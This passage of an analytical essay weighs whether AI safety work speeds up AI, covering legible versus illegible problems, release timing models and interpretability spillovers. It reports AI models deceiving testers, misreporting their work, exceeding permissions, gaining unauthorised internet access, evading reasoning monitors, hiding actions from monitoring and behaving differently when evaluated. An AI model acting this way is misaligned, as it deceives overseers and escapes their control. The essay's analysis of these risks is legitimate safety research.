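Adding a third laboratory that launches regardless of what the others do would change the result for the pair as well. The race would happen without them, so holding back would prevent nothing and they would lose any new lessons. Several critics of Ngo's essay argued this way. One imagined that everyone worried about catastrophic risk had avoided work on AI capabilities 15 years ago. The critic said that Google Brain, Facebook's AI researchers, Nvidia and many academics would have carried on. The critic accepted that progress would have been slower and less focused, which makes the safety researchers' contribution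 eventually redundant rather than strictly redundant. But the critic also thought that no heads of AI companies would be giving public warnings, and that anyone who tried to warn politicians would look like an outsider.

Ngo proposes that people act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, because others may copy them, their behaviour helps to set norms, and people who think alike tend to make the same decisions. He also thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. In the hope of limiting harm, someone might join a company they considered unethical, but they would be less likely to do so if they followed this rule.

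The rule amounts to using a group baseline, but it doesn't guarantee Ngo's conclusion. Another participant noticed that the critic had followed the same rule, imagining what would happen if everyone who was worried stayed away, and had concluded that those people should take part. The two sides disagree about what the rest of the world would have done with the extra time, and choosing a baseline can't settle that.

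### Blaming and crediting a whole movement

The group can be larger than three teams of researchers. *Capacity-building* means recruiting, training and supporting people who might work on a problem. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post, argues that such programmes are valuable mainly because they influence people's careers. It draws on 2020 and 2023 surveys that asked a few hundred people what had led them towards work on global catastrophic risks. The post acknowledges that these programmes can do harm, but says they are likely to be very positive when thoughtful and well-informed people run them.

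A commenter objected that earlier capacity-building had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought that if those count, the work had probably done much more harm than good so far, but that it wasn't clear they should count.

Habryka found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people can look for ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh the acceleration caused by the three companies. Another participant agreed and expected a world without the movement to be worse off, because it would face the same risks more blindly and have less time to prepare usefully.

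Habryka's rule is right, but it doesn't guarantee that the benefits are larger. It also applies to each part of the benefit separately. Perhaps other scientists would have started to worry about AI as it improved. If so, the movement should get credit only for making the concern arrive earlier. The same is true of the companies, since other people might have founded similar ones later.

The movement's past record is also the wrong baseline for deciding whether to fund a training course next year. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will exist whether or not the course goes ahead. The participant who agreed with Habryka expected new programmes to cause much less acceleration than old ones had, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now work on AI. One more recruit changes little in a field that crowded, but might matter a great deal in a small one like safety. Ngo would probably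 distrust this argument, since he thinks people easily convince themselves that their own small contribution to AI progress does no harm. A funder can partly guard against this by asking what would happen if every similar programme used the same reasoning, and by counting the extra safety researchers in that case too.

Even if we judge the movement as a whole, we can compare it with at least two baselines. Participants in the discussion of Ngo's essay disagreed about which one to use when asking whether the movement had defeated its own purpose. One imagined that safety researchers had never existed, and thought that AI would then be less well aligned at any given level of capability. Another wanted to compare what they did with obvious alternatives, such as caring about safety but refusing to join the companies or advance capabilities. The movement could easily have done better than the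 first baseline but worse than the second. The first participant's measure also leaves out acceleration, because AI could be better aligned at each level of capability and still reach dangerous levels before people were ready.

### A history without the movement

In *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* (2025), David Manheim tried to describe the first of these worlds in detail. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

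Image recognition still improves, though companies take longer to build on it. Around 2021, cloud computing companies quietly start selling language models as an ordinary business service. Few developers pay for training on human preferences, because it is expensive and customers can block offensive words themselves. In 2025, a telephone company's automated agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises. Businesses respond to failures like this by buying better monitoring tools, and nobody suggests a pause.

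Then the large companies discover how much models improve with size. By then chips are better and more plentiful, so a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. Progress becomes very fast, much of it out of public view inside companies. By 2028 the scenario has roughly caught up with *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid progress, and people only start to treat safety as urgent when it is probably too late. The ending relies on the overhang argument that Christiano used to defend RLHF.

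Manheim applies his baseline consistently by removing the companies and the concern about safety together, so the movement gets both the blame for an earlier start and the credit for the warnings. He also admits that a story is not evidence.

However, the scenario does more than remove the movement. Hinton and Russell might have become worried without Yudkowsky. Chips are plentiful partly because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to other manufacturers during the pandemic. Manheim gives reasons for the licensing, including pressure from European regulators and a shortage of chips for cars, but it does not follow from the absence of people worried about AI. Lewis's method would make one small change and let history continue from there, whereas this scenario makes additional changes, some of which help produce the frightening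 ending.

One critic thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours. Thinking machines were already a standard subject in philosophy courses and science fiction, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match human abilities. In the critic's view, Yudkowsky helped connect founders with investors, which sped up work that many others were also attempting. The critic guessed that without him and Bostrom, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind, with different people in charge and less work on alignment.

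Manheim objected that this treats technology as predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, with their own goals and incentives, would have chosen to concentrate on language models, and he gave solar power as an example of a technology neglected for decades. He also thought that founders' beliefs have a lasting effect on how a company treats safety.

Another critic suggested that the world might have returned to a path like ours. A company selling artificial companions could have rediscovered large language models, and harm to its users could have led politicians to ask how to give AI systems human values. The critic later conceded that this was unlikely, since real companies had done so little about badly behaved chatbots. Manheim replied that engineers often fix faults without a theory of what is wrong. If they thought of language models as parrots, they would patch each mistake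 and see no reason to prepare for more powerful systems.

Manheim and his first critic agree that without the movement, AI would have started later and received less attention to safety. They disagree about whether the delay would have lasted. If AI would still have been six months to a year behind when it became dangerous, the world lost that much time because of the movement, and the safety work the movement inspired has to be worth more than the lost time. If progress would have caught up by 2028, as in Manheim's scenario, the world lost very little time, and even modest safety work could have made up for it.

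## Case: safety problems that block a product's release

If RLHF sped up AI, it did so by making chatbots better products. Safety work can also speed up AI by removing the last reason not to release a system. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argued from this possibility that some safety research may do more harm than good. With his argument, a critic can call a project both redundant and accelerating without switching baselines.

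Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, divides safety problems into *legible* and *illegible* ones. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well let the system be released anyway. He admits that this is a spectrum. "Visible" and "hidden" are plainer words for the same distinction.

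A chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons has a visible problem, as does one that says it wants to exterminate humanity. Dai gave no examples of hidden problems in the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss a real one as no problem at all. So many people asked for examples that he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the risk that advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AI systems will be bad at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research.

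If leaders hold a powerful system back only until the visible problems look solved, then solving those problems sooner brings its release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Dai concluded that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for anyone worried about human extinction. He reached this conclusion while trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

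### Release at the later of two dates

Let C be the month in which a system's capabilities are ready and V the month in which somebody solves the visible problem. If the company insists on having both, then:

release date = the later of C and V

In an invented example, a company's new system has the capabilities it needs in month 24. Thirty of its staff are working on a visible safety problem, which they would solve in month 30 without help. An outside researcher gives them an idea that lets them solve it in month 26, so the company releases the system four months earlier.

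The baseline for both effects is the world in which the researcher contributes nothing. Customers in that world also get a system with the problem solved, so the researcher's fix makes the released system no safer. But people working on hidden problems have four months less to work than they would have had. The critic can therefore say both that the company would have solved the problem anyway and that the researcher sped up the release, since both are true relative to the same baseline. The proof that redundant work cannot accelerate anything covers only strict redundancy, so it does not apply to this result, which arrived early.

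The acceleration is also unusually large for the lead time. In the earlier invented example, a twelve-month lead brought powerful AI forward by less than four days. Here a four-month lead brings release forward by four months, because nothing else was delaying it.

That depends on when the capabilities are ready, as the next table shows.

| Capabilities ready | Release without the researcher | Release with the researcher | Time lost for hidden problems | Extra free time for the company's team before release |
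|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 26 | 4 months | None |
| Month 28 | Month 30 | Month 28 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 36 | None | 4 months |

The last two columns always add up to four months. The team is free from V until release, so any part of the four months that doesn't bring release forward gives the team more free time before release. If the visible problem is the last obstacle, the team is free only once the system is released. If capabilities are the last obstacle, the researcher causes no acceleration and the whole team gains four months.

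The team might not spend those months on hidden problems. Suppose twelve people are already working on them. In the middle row, they lose two months each, or two person-years. The team of thirty gains five person-years, so the trade is worthwhile if more than two-fifths of that time goes to hidden problems and the work is equally good. But a company is more likely to move the team to whatever is blocking its next product. Dai recognised this tendency when he urged people and organisations to change direction once a problem becomes visible, and warned that their natural momentum would keep them going in the same direction.

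One commenter distrusted this kind of argument because it discourages people from doing something plainly good on the grounds that others will respond badly. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. Someone replied that even a very capable system does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. The reply is right for measuring effects, because an individual baseline includes responses such as releasing a product once the last obstacle is gone. The commenter's distinction may still matter for deciding whom to blame.

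### Would a company really wait?

In the example, the company delays release until the problem is solved. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, citing the Pentagon's $200 million contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was announced about a week after a scandal over offensive posts by xAI's chatbot. Another commenter expected competition to make companies release even a system with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third blamed software companies' habit of releasing first and fixing later, which became possible when they moved from selling discs to running programs on their own servers.

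Dai answered that one can replace "legible" in his argument with "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning likely to hold up a release. This change makes the argument valid, but it no longer counts against work on a problem that leaders understand and would ignore. Carlsmith's job may be an example. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a mediocre model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, but with a worse spec.

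A company may also wait for a while and then release the system with the problem unsolved. Suppose again that capabilities are ready in month 24, and that the company can add the fix after release.

| How long the company is willing to wait | Without the researcher | With the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Release in month 25, unfixed until month 30 | Release in month 25, unfixed until month 26 |
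| 3 months | Release in month 27, unfixed until month 30 | Release in month 26, already fixed |
| 6 months or more | Release in month 30, already fixed | Release in month 26, already fixed |

Dai's charge fits only the bottom row. In the top row, the researcher prevents four months of public use of an unfixed system and doesn't speed anything up. In the middle row, the researcher brings release forward by one month but prevents three months of such use.

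Usually nobody knows how patient a company will be. Let u be the chance that this one would wait only three months, and suppose that otherwise it would wait for as long as necessary. Count each month lost for hidden problems as 1 unit of harm, and each month with the unfixed system on sale as D units. The researcher's expected net effect is:

u × (3D − 1) − (1 − u) × 4 = 3u(D + 1) − 4

This is positive when u is greater than 4 / (3(D + 1)). If D is 3, the researcher does good on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the company would lose patience. If D is 99, a chance of about 1.3% is enough.

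The size of D matters for anyone who wants to act on the argument. One reader of Dai's post decided to care slightly less about AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies say they will hold back systems that could help with such attacks, so these problems seem likely to block a release. But the harm from releasing such a system unfixed could be enormous, in which case even a small chance of it would outweigh the lost months.

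### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI gave some evidence of its patience in 2026. In August it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, a model that could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. After a July security incident involving its AI agents, it had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and it launched the model two days later.

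OpenAI soon stopped again, after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. Training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the title of ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

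During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". This problem was separate from the one behind the training pause, which involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

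OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. Customers who would have had a new Astra model in October therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer.

These events are good evidence that a visible safety problem can hold up a release even under heavy competition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a rival model on the day the cancellation became public. The events are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would wait six months, as the bottom row of the table requires. They also don't show that it waited purely for safety reasons, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, just as a chatbot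 without RLHF would have been. OpenAI was also under legal pressure, since Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

A delayed product does not necessarily delay powerful AI by the same amount, either. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's underlying model and train it further for later versions, so work on capabilities could continue while customers waited. If a researcher had given OpenAI a complete fix in September, GPT-6.1 might have gone on sale in October, but GPT-6.2 might still have appeared on 17 November. The fix would then have brought one product forward by weeks without speeding up its successor.

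The training pauses are more relevant to when powerful AI arrives because they interrupted the work that produces new capabilities. They lasted about 25 days in total, excluding the runs that OpenAI held back for longer. If better security had made both pauses unnecessary, the affected training might have been that much further ahead. That is near the top of Christiano's range of one to four weeks for the effect of ChatGPT, although he was estimating when AGI would arrive and these pauses affected only one company.

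Other companies matter because the first dangerous system might come from any of them. In the invented example, suppose a rival will release an equally powerful system in month 27 whether or not the researcher does the work. The researcher then brings the first such release forward by one month, from 27 to 26, instead of by four. If the rival is waiting for a solution to the same problem and the researcher publishes the idea, both companies may release sooner. To claim the full four months, a critic therefore has to show that the visible problem is delaying every company close to release.

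### Releases with known faults

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite having found and published a serious weakness in it. Advanced models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade these monitors. The finding came mostly from tests in which researchers had told the model to try, and OpenAI said it was taking the trend seriously.

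Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also noted that Astra is remarkably aware of when people are evaluating it, which raises the worry that it may behave well to pass. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

OpenAI could answer that Astra was safer overall. After the July incident, it designed a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, while Astra never did. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI built this test, so the fault was at least partly hidden when that model went on sale. Two months after the incident, a similar tendency to exceed permissions was visible enough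 in GPT-6.1 to help stop its release.

The weakness in monitoring is harder to fit into Dai's original division. It was visible to OpenAI's leaders, who could read about it in their own company's report, but it did not block the release. This supports Dai's decision to narrow the argument to problems that hold up deployment. Someone who makes Astra's successors easier to monitor may also be improving systems that OpenAI would release even without the improvement. Dai's charge does not apply to that work, even though the problem is well known.

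Safety research on a visible problem does not always bring its solution closer. One commenter mentioned research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules. If defences keep failing, the results can support a more cautious policy. In the two-date model, such research shows leaders that the problem is still unsolved, so they move V later. The internal tests of GPT-6.1 had this effect, because without them OpenAI might have released the model in October.

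### A quick fix and a good fix

The example so far assumes that the fix in month 26 is as good as the month 30 fix would have been. But a hurried fix might satisfy the company's tests without solving the problem. The researcher would then have brought the release forward and made the product less safe, which is worse than what Dai charges. His definition covers this case, because the wait ends when the problem no longer *looks* unsolved to the people in charge.

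Outsiders have trouble telling the difference. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The repairs may be excellent, but the company decides when it has fixed a problem and has the most to gain from saying so.

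A fix can also make a hidden problem worse. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* worried more about this effect than about the lost time, and named RLHF as the main example. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar tension, in which a model can behave better in alignment tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Both changes happened in the same model, but this does not show that training for good behaviour made the reasoning harder to monitor. Another possible cause is a new technique called recurrent depth. OpenAI denies that it was the main cause, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts the denial.

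On the other hand, a safety researcher may produce a better fix than a company's staff would have managed under pressure to release. The work then improves the released system even if the company would have waited for a fix anyway. An earlier fix can also leave time for testing. If capabilities are ready in month 28 and the fix in month 26, the team can spend two months looking for mistakes before release. Without the researcher, the team would finish the fix in month 30 and could release the system the same day.

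Work on a visible problem may also be necessary preparation for work on a hidden one. Dai recognised this as Christiano's defence of RLHF, but questioned how much the later work depended on RLHF and how promising current approaches to the hidden problem were. He also asked whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

A commenter had a different reason for working on visible problems. Just before AI systems become dangerous, researchers may be able to demonstrate the faults in *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular fault. The demonstrations make a problem more visible but also much easier to study, so the commenter thought it could be a mistake to abandon the problem just as progress became possible. Dai had compared visible and hidden problems assuming they were equally tractable, and the commenter was right that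 they often are not.

When a problem is costing a company sales every week, the company has a strong reason to assign its best people to it. An additional researcher may then advance the solution by days instead of months, so both the acceleration and any benefit would be small. Dai's phrase "low or even negative" covers this possibility, and low seems more likely than strongly negative for someone joining a large team on a well-known problem. The main reason to choose a hidden problem would then be that few people are working on it.

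### Making hidden problems visible

Dai thinks the most important work is to make hidden problems visible, and that success at this is almost as good as solving them. The model shows why. Suppose capabilities are ready in month 24, the company solves its visible problem in month 26, and nobody in charge has noticed a second problem. The company releases the system in month 26 with the second problem unsolved. Now suppose a researcher convinces the company's leaders in month 18 that the second problem is serious, and solving it takes twelve months. If the company is willing to wait, it will release the system in month 30 with both problems solved. The researcher has delayed release by four months and made the system safer.

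Dai warned people who succeed in making a hidden problem visible that further work on it can become harmful, because that problem may now be the only thing delaying release while others remain hidden. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had exposed itself to a similar danger by concentrating its public warnings on an AI takeover caused by misalignment. After a breakthrough in alignment, the public would think the reason for caution had gone, even though other serious problems remained.

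Making problems visible can also bring release forward, though Dai, who recommends it, wrote that it does not. In the example, suppose that without the researcher, the company's leaders would have noticed the second problem in month 22, solved it in month 34 and released the system that month. By convincing them in month 18, the researcher brings release forward from month 34 to month 30, and customers get a system with both problems solved in either case. Dai's objection to solving visible problems therefore also applies to making problems visible, whenever leaders would have recognised the problem before release anyway.

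So his advice depends on how many problems will become visible without help. A commenter thought this might be the real disagreement between Dai and researchers who work on current models, and cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. On the commenter's interpretation, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will recognise by the time they are about to release systems powerful enough to transform the world. He can then have a solution ready when they want one. This leaves less time for the problems they still can't see if the companies would have waited for a solution, but it could prevent a disaster if they would have released their systems without one.

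Dai is less optimistic that leaders will notice what matters. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he listed the problems he had tried to make visible and wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining all of them to the relevant people. One hope was that future AI advisers might understand them. In the discussion of his earlier post, he suggested that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders do not realise they shouldn't base decisions on visible problems alone. A leader who understood this would have a reason to delay release even after solving every visible problem. Faster work on those problems would then free people to look for others, and would no longer determine the release date.

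## Case: interpretability findings and ideas that were kept private

A researcher who has made a discovery can still decide whether to share it. The baseline for that decision is a world in which the researcher has made the same discovery but keeps it private. The choice comes up often in interpretability, which tries to determine what a model's internal parts compute. Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings. A safety researcher might use such a scan to discover that a model is lying, but an engineer might also use it to learn why the model is bad at arithmetic.

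### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best-documented spillover from interpretability begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears early in a letter and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Okonkwo" next.

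Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, describe how two layers of attention can do this:

1. In the first layer, each position receives a copy of the token just before it. The position of "Okonkwo" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. In the second layer, the new "Mrs" looks for an earlier position that carries this information, finds "Okonkwo" and copies it.

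Attention is expensive because the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i is the summary, y_i is the output, and the model learns A, B, C and D in training. Doubling the length of a long text only slightly more than doubles the computation. But these models were worse at language than Transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

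Fu and colleagues took the idea for their tests from Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that abilities like the ones tested account for most of a Transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. In the induction head test, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of 30 tokens, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model gets pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and has to output "2". Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on each test, using two earlier state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and H3, which they designed to pass the tests.

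| Design | Induction head test (% correct) | Associative recall test (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

H3 combines two state-space models by multiplication. In its simplest form, the output is:

Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each with its own learned weights. The "shift" model stores the last few tokens, and the "diagonal" model can store something for the rest of the text. In the example, when "2" arrives, the shift model holds the previous token, "a", so the first multiplication passes "2" to the diagonal model, which stores it. When "a" returns at the end, the second multiplication outputs the stored "2".

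H3 also did well on ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer and at least 24.0 for the two earlier state-space designs.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) then generalised the design. H3 alternates twice between combining information from different positions and multiplying by a version of the input. Hyena can repeat this any number of times, and a small neural network determines how much weight each earlier position gets. Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena matched a Transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

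### Would these designs have come later?

Fu and colleagues say that the induction-heads paper inspired their tests. Poli and colleagues cite it as a source for theirs and as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity on language, which was a reason to look for an alternative that needs less compute. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) reports that two capabilities teams, apparently these two, confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation for their papers.

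This shows influence, but the designs might have appeared just as soon if Anthropic had kept the finding private. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, an existing variant of attention that needs less compute. The associative recall test also came from a different source, so they would still have had a test on which earlier state-space models did worse than attention. But they might have missed how serious the weakness was, since Gated State Spaces scored 78% on that test and barely above chance on the one from the induction-heads work.

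Researchers could also have gotten most of H3's best improvement over the Transformer without the new layer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer's 20.6. The older Gated State Spaces, also combined with two attention layers, reached 19.8, even though it did badly on both tests on its own.

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a review of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention in language. It also says that FlashConv, the software Fu and colleagues wrote to run H3 quickly on graphics chips, is a direct ancestor of later software of this kind. FlashConv adapts earlier work on using chips efficiently, so this part of H3's influence has no obvious connection with induction heads.

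The review places H3 on the path to Mamba, a state-space design from late 2023 in which the input determines what is kept in memory. Tri Dao, who co-led the work on H3, designed Mamba with Albert Gu, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Researchers still used recall to judge such designs, and *Zoology* (2023), a paper on measuring and improving it, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads work. Hyena's best-known descendants are the Evo models, which are trained on DNA. Neither H3 nor Hyena has replaced the Transformer in publicly described language models, but the leading companies reveal too little about their strongest models to rule out some borrowing.

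A forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a previously theoretical danger. A commenter, apparently Chan, replied that as far as they knew, no capabilities advance credited to interpretability had reached the best models of the time. They thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, since so few advances of any kind last, but added that a single success could have a very large effect.

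The same baseline must also exclude what safety researchers learned from the induction-heads paper. Another commenter on the case study argued that published attempts to use interpretability for capabilities far outnumbered attempts to use it for alignment. They knew of only one new alignment method from interpretability, which steers a model by adding numbers to its internal activations. Others suggested a similar method inspired by research on a model that plays the board game Othello, and work on editing a model's stored facts.

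The commenter, apparently Chan, objected that most interpretability researchers are trying to understand models in general, so it is unfair to judge them by how many alignment methods they have produced. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit is still only hoped for. Anyone who counts that possible benefit should also count the capabilities advances the same understanding might lead to.

### Publish, share or stay silent

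Hobbhahn and Chan favoured publishing by default. Alignment probably needs many people to build on one another's work, and newcomers can't read documents that circulate privately. Authors also check their work more carefully when strangers will read it. But a finding can also improve a model directly, give capabilities researchers an idea or provide tools that speed up their experiments. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they expected the danger to grow because better tools would probably help both alignment and capabilities research. They also warned that a few findings do most of the good and most of the harm, so publishing five minor results safely is little evidence of what a major one will do.

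One of their historical claims is too strong. They write that interpretability had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains", and name the two papers as exceptions. But the papers' authors had confirmed only what motivated their work, so even those two may not be exceptions.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supports interpretability research but does not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if researchers ever understand models well enough to make a strategic difference, he expects them to come across serious capabilities improvements first. He would like people at different organisations to share findings freely within a network whose members promise not to use them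 to advance capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan also recommend showing risky work to a few trusted people first. This gives publication a second baseline. Suppose a finding would have the following invented effects:

| Who learns of the finding | Safety benefit | Harm from acceleration | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody except the author | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A trusted network | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| Everyone | 10 | 6 | +4 |

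Publication is better than silence by 4 units. It is worse than sharing with the network by 2, because it adds only 3 units of benefit and 5 of harm. The basic case for publishing mostly uses the first comparison and the proposals for a network use the second, and both are consistent. A defender of publishing would switch baselines by counting all 10 units of benefit but only 5 of harm, on the grounds that the network would have caused the other unit anyway. A critic would switch baselines by counting only 3 units of benefit but all 6 of harm.

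The choice therefore depends on how much of the benefit a small network can supply. Hobbhahn and Chan think that most of a project's direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community. A commenter on Soares's post thought this underestimated the cost of secrecy, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. If the network could supply only 2 of the 10 units, sharing with it would have a net effect of +1, and publication would be better.

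The commenter imagined two worlds five years later and preferred the first. In that world, capabilities are six months further ahead, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily. In the second, capabilities are six months behind and nobody has the tools. This comparison measures both the acceleration and the safety benefit against a world without the tools, though the six months are a guess. Delay also affects the benefit, because Amodei argues that AI is advancing so quickly that interpretability must move fast to mature in time.

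People also disagree about what follows from the small size of the interpretability field. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publishing must help interpretability relatively more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on it. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued instead that capabilities researchers will get more use out of any finding, because there are more of them and their problem is easier. Someone replied that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, whereas a workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. Here again the benefit and the harm are unequally redundant, which favours publication only if the finding offers such an approach.

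A rule for the whole field should be judged against a group baseline. One participant guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, even though almost no individual has a noticeable effect. Another accepted that the effect might be substantial but thought the trade was bad because the norms would slow interpretability too.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Stephen Casper, another AI researcher, questioned whether work that is too dangerous to publish is often worth doing. They were comparing it with a different project the researcher could do instead, since an unpublished finding still takes up the researcher's time. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* similarly recommends that cautious researchers consider safer topics, within or outside interpretability.

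### Ideas that a group in Prague kept to itself

Sometimes a group keeps an idea private and others develop it anyway. In the discussion of Ngo's *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit described the first retreat of his research group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) in Prague, in early 2023. The group thought language models were weak partly because they lacked a scratchpad for working things out. It also thought an obvious next step was harnesses, the software around a model that lets it use tools and take one action after another. These seemed like easy ways to improve capabilities, so ACS wrote nothing about them and carried on with its theoretical work.

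Others built both, and Kulveit complained that a group gets roughly no credit for steps it does not take. He thought that if ACS had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and more famous. Instead, ACS had trouble keeping people and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Someone replied that ACS had at least not brought everyone's death closer.

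Whether ACS deserves credit for staying silent depends on what publication would have done. If publishing the ideas would have brought powerful AI forward by ten days, keeping them private delayed it by ten days. If the ideas were strictly redundant, neither choice would have changed the timing. A funder therefore can't condemn another group for speeding up AI by publishing such ideas and also deny ACS any credit because somebody else was about to have them. A group would make the reverse mistake if it took credit for the delay from keeping some ideas private but excused its own publications as things everyone was about to discover.

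Kulveit's description of what ACS gave up also assumes that the group would have done more than publish a blog post. To become rich and famous, it would probably have had to spend years getting more out of existing models. If ACS measures its sacrifice against that scenario, it should measure the delay against it too, and the delay would probably be longer. It should also subtract any safety benefit it gave up. An early explanation of how harnesses would turn chatbots into agents might have given safety researchers more time to prepare, unless they were about to hear it from someone else.

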